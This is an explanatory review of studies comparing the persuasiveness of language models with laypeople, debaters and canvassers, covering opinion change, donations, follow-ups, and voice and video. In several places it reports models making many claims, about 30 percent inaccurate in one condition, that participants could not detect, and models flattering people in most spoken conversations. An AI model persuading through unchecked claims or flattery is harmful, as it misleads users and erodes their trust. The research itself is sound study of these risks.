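The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the best model, instructions and training. They used one part of their data to identify the most promising conditions and another to measure the result. The average effect was 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. In those conversations the models made 22.5 claims on average, about 30 percent of which were inaccurate.

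## Language models against expert human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether skilled people are more persuasive than a language model, which the 2025 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues couldn't show. The human persuaders ranged from members of the public to world champion debaters. The AI was more persuasive than every group, but when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person, it only tied with the strongest group.

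### How the contest worked

The researchers, mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. These produced 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Three experiments measured opinions and the fourth measured donations.

In the opinion experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy. Software then randomly assigned each participant to a human persuader, an AI persuader or a control conversation with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political subject. The conversations were typed and could last up to ten turns, but typically lasted six turns and 14 minutes. Participants then rated the position again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

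The AI persuaders were six commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They were told to present facts and evidence, the strategy that had worked best in the 2025 experiment. The platform blocked copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human persuaders' messages. The human persuaders also couldn't type while they waited for a reply, so they had to compose every message during the conversation.

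### Laypeople, debaters and canvassers

There were four groups of human persuaders:

- The random laypeople were 132 members of an online research panel, who earned £12 an hour and a £10 bonus if they finished in the top tenth.
- The tournament winners were 87 people from the same panel. They came from roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a four-round persuasion contest.
- The elite debaters were 56 people who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They chose the ten positions by vote and had about eight paid hours each to research them.
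- The canvassers were 19 professionals from a British fundraising firm who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour.

The best persuader in each group except the random laypeople won £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a per-conversation bonus that rose with their effectiveness relative to the AI's.

| Persuader | Effect on opinions (points) | AI's lead (points) |
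|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's effect was therefore about 13 points. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the human groups.

These are group averages, so an exceptional individual might still have beaten the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues looked for such a person and found none, with the highest individual estimate at 9.9 points, 4 below the AI's. However, each debater had held only about 18 conversations in the first experiment, so the individual estimates are imprecise, and the statistical method pulls them towards the group average. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than the AI's. Chance alone would have produced about 16 if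 the humans had been as good as the AI, so the data give little sign that any individual was more persuasive.

### Making the AI write like a person

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived in less than a second. To find out how much these differences mattered, the researchers tried improving the debaters and, separately, slowing down the AI.

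Forty-three of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI and read its instructions. They could also review their earlier conversations to see how far each had moved the other person's opinion and what the AI would have written at any point in them. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54 percent more checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance. The AI led the debaters by 6.0 points in the experiment before the coaching and led the coached group by 4.1 points in the experiment after it.

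The slowed AI had to wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep its messages to an average of about 51 words. Models follow instructions about length only loosely, so the researchers reset the target every day. If E is the desired average, M the model's average so far and p the share of the conversations already collected, the new target is

(E − pM) / (1 − p).

For example, a model that has averaged 60 words halfway through the experiment gets a target of (51 − 30)/0.5 = 42 words for the rest. In the end the slowed AI averaged 55 words.

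The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when it was slowed. The difference between them was 0.0 points, with a 95 percent interval from −1.7 to 1.6, while the unrestricted AI did 4.2 points better than the slowed one. The slowed AI and the debaters weren't perfectly matched. Participants exchanged more turns with the slowed AI (6.4 compared with 4.7), so it wrote about 350 words per conversation and the debaters about 280. The unrestricted AI wrote about 1,900.

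The AI's lead over the best humans came from how much it could write in the time available. But its tie with elite debaters who had practised against it is still a very good result, and speed can't explain it.

### Why more claims might persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra text persuades people because it contains more factual claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims, on a logarithmic scale, explained 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. The relationship was about as strong among the human groups alone.

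Participants' ratings of their partners fit this account. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments, and of how much they had learned, by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 or 7 points. The slowed AI also seemed more human to them.

The R² of 0.89 describes the fit across 13 averages, so it reveals little about how well claims predict one person's change of mind. Nobody randomly assigned the number of claims, and the slowed AI also differed from the unrestricted one in length and speed. The coaching figures imply that the debaters made about three claims per conversation before coaching and between four and five afterwards, yet they tied with a slowed AI that made 12. Either a debater's claims were more persuasive than the AI's, or something else in the debaters' messages made up the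 difference.

Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with changes of opinion, and counting only accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than counting all claims (R² = 0.75). Participants also seemed unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, since the share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of 0.05 with their sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

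The study can't show why more claims persuade. Each one may add a little, people may treat a long list as a sign of a strong case, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. In that last case, the persuader wouldn't need to know what the listener cares about. If each claim independently had a 5 percent chance of being that argument, 12 claims would have a 46 percent chance of including at least one, since 1 − 0.95^12 ≈ 0.46, and 37 claims would have an 85 percent chance.

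Under any of these explanations, the AI's measured advantage seems to come more from fast recall and writing than from deeper insight into individuals. That fits the earlier finding that personal details added less than half a point to a model's effect. A passive learner could plausibly gain the same advantage, because text contains a vast number of facts and ready-made arguments. The experiment doesn't rule out insight, though, because a model still has to choose facts that answer what the other person has just written, and none of the tests measured how well it chose.

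In 71 percent of their conversations, the human persuaders said they relied more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and the AI's lead over them was 6.0 points.

### Raising money for charity

People can change a rating without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus.

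Compared with a control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The canvassers were also typing to strangers who had joined a paid study, which is unlike their usual work.

The number of claims may not explain this result. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by several of the same researchers, compared 15 combinations of models and conversation styles. The combinations that changed attitudes most weren't the ones that changed behaviour most. How much people said they had learned correlated strongly with the change in attitudes (0.87), but the paper concludes that information didn't drive behaviour.

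For the donation experiment, the researchers therefore told the AI to use facts about what a donation would achieve. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all 14 questions about the conversation, including whether it had helped them plan how to give. Since the AI scored higher on everything, the ratings may only show that people felt convinced. The experiment also didn't include a slowed AI, so it can't show whether speed mattered here too.

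### What was left after five to ten months

In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again. In the opinion experiments, 2,782 people answered, between five and ten months after their conversations.

| | Right after the conversation | At the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect | 12.9 points | 1.9 points |
| Human persuaders' effect | 7.3 points | 0.4 points |

The AI's remaining effect was small but probably real, with a 95 percent interval from 0.4 to 3.3 points. The humans' effect was too small to distinguish from zero, though it could have been as large as 1.9 points. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new £1 decision about four and a half months later.

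Most of the fading seems to happen early. In the 2025 experiment, about 40 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month, and the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* reports about a third for a separate study of voters. If the effect shrank to 40 percent of its size every month, about 1 percent would remain after five months. The 2026 follow-up found 14 percent, so a small part of the change seems to last much longer than the rest. This comparison is rough because the studies used different models and issues.

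The follow-up is evidence that the original changes weren't only politeness towards the researchers, since people who were just being polite would have little reason to give a similar answer months later. It also shows that a persuader who can talk to someone only once will have changed their opinion very little by the following year. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

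### Other comparisons with human persuaders

Earlier evidence is less favourable to the AI. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, models were almost exactly as persuasive as people. The difference was 0.02 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance, although results varied a lot between studies.

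This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2026 result. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which are far weaker than the models in the newer experiments. Seven of the 12 tested a single written message, usually under 200 words. A person writing one short message in advance isn't disadvantaged by being slow, so the experiment with the slowed AI would lead us to expect a tie. The same goes for *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (2025), in which GPT-4's written messages rivalled those of human experts and did better on some issues. But Hölbling and colleagues found no significant effect of conversation format on its own, perhaps because they had so few studies.

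Lisa Argyle and colleagues found that neither conversation nor tailored messages worked better than one basic argument, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026). This result is harder to reconcile with the idea that conversation lets the AI use its speed. It also contrasts with the 2025 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which conversations clearly beat a single message.

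*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest independent support. Participants answered puzzles about subjects such as physics and probability, discussed some of them by text with an advisor, and could then change their answers. They relied on AI advisors 83 percent of the time and on human advisors 65 percent. Being right gave advisors little advantage unless the participant had started out confident, which is similar to what Hackenburg and colleagues found for accurate claims. However, Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the strategy most closely associated with success, so facts may matter less for puzzles than for policies.

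The human advisors in that experiment were ordinary participants, so it supports the finding that the AI is more persuasive than laypeople. The evidence comparing the AI with debaters and canvassers still comes from one research team.

### Persuasion by voice and video

If the AI wins because people type slowly, the humans should do better when speaking. At the pace of talk radio, about 165 words a minute, a debater could say roughly 260 words in the 95 seconds it took to type 54 words. The AI would gain nothing from writing quickly, because its average message would take nearly two minutes to listen to. No available experiment has tested this by having an AI and a human persuade people aloud under the same conditions.

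Spoken AI can change opinions. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people in Britain either talked to GPT-4o about feminism for up to 12 minutes or, as a control, recorded their own views. The model had a position to defend but no instruction to persuade. On a scale from 0 to 10, opinions moved towards the model's position by 0.96 points when it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, and by 0.38 points when it argued that feminism had gone too far. These shifts correspond to about 10 and 4 points on a 100-point scale, but the subject and instructions differed too much from those in the text studies for a fair comparison.

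The model flattered people or avoided challenging them in about nine conversations out of ten. People it treated this way found the conversation more persuasive, but their opinions didn't change any more than other people's. Jones and colleagues found the opposite for flattery. Neither team assigned flattery at random, and Frantzi and colleagues had little to compare because very few of the spoken conversations lacked it.

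Moore, Goodman and colleagues also tested speech in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026). Speaking with GPT-5 changed the opinions of 24 people more than a control conversation did. However, the participants could read a transcript as they listened, and the group was too small for a useful comparison with text.

In both of these experiments, a language model wrote the replies and a speech synthesizer read them aloud. The experiments therefore show that arguments learned mainly from text still persuade people who hear them, but not whether a model could learn from recordings how to persuade with tone of voice or well-timed pauses.

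The evidence on video is more indirect. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that text conversations with chatbots changed views on immigration more than a video of a human advocate did. But the video lasted only 30 to 60 seconds, enough for perhaps 80 to 165 words, while the chatbots typically wrote 614 words. The human in the video also couldn't answer questions. Hackenburg and colleagues cite two studies suggesting that being seen isn't a large advantage in itself. One found that political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text, and the other found that skilled, non-judgemental listening added nothing to the persuasive effect of video conversations.

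### Strangers, volunteers and finished assistants

The participants in the 2026 contest were volunteers in a paid online study, and they spent about 15 minutes on a stranger's political arguments. Few people would give an unsolicited message that much attention. Much everyday persuasion also takes place between people who know each other. A doctor or close friend starts with trust that an anonymous debater lacks, so outperforming the debater doesn't show that an AI would be more persuasive than a doctor or friend.

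The contest is weaker evidence about passive learning than about AI persuasion. All six models were assistants that had gone through heavy post-training, which could have taught them to write clearly, stay polite under disagreement and answer the point someone has just made, all of which would help in an argument. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test any model before and after this training, so their results don't show how much of the AI's 13 points came from learning from text and how much from feedback. The best evidence on that is still the 2025 comparison of open models with identical post-training. The researchers also chose the AI's strategy, so the contest doesn't show that the AI would have found the best one itself.
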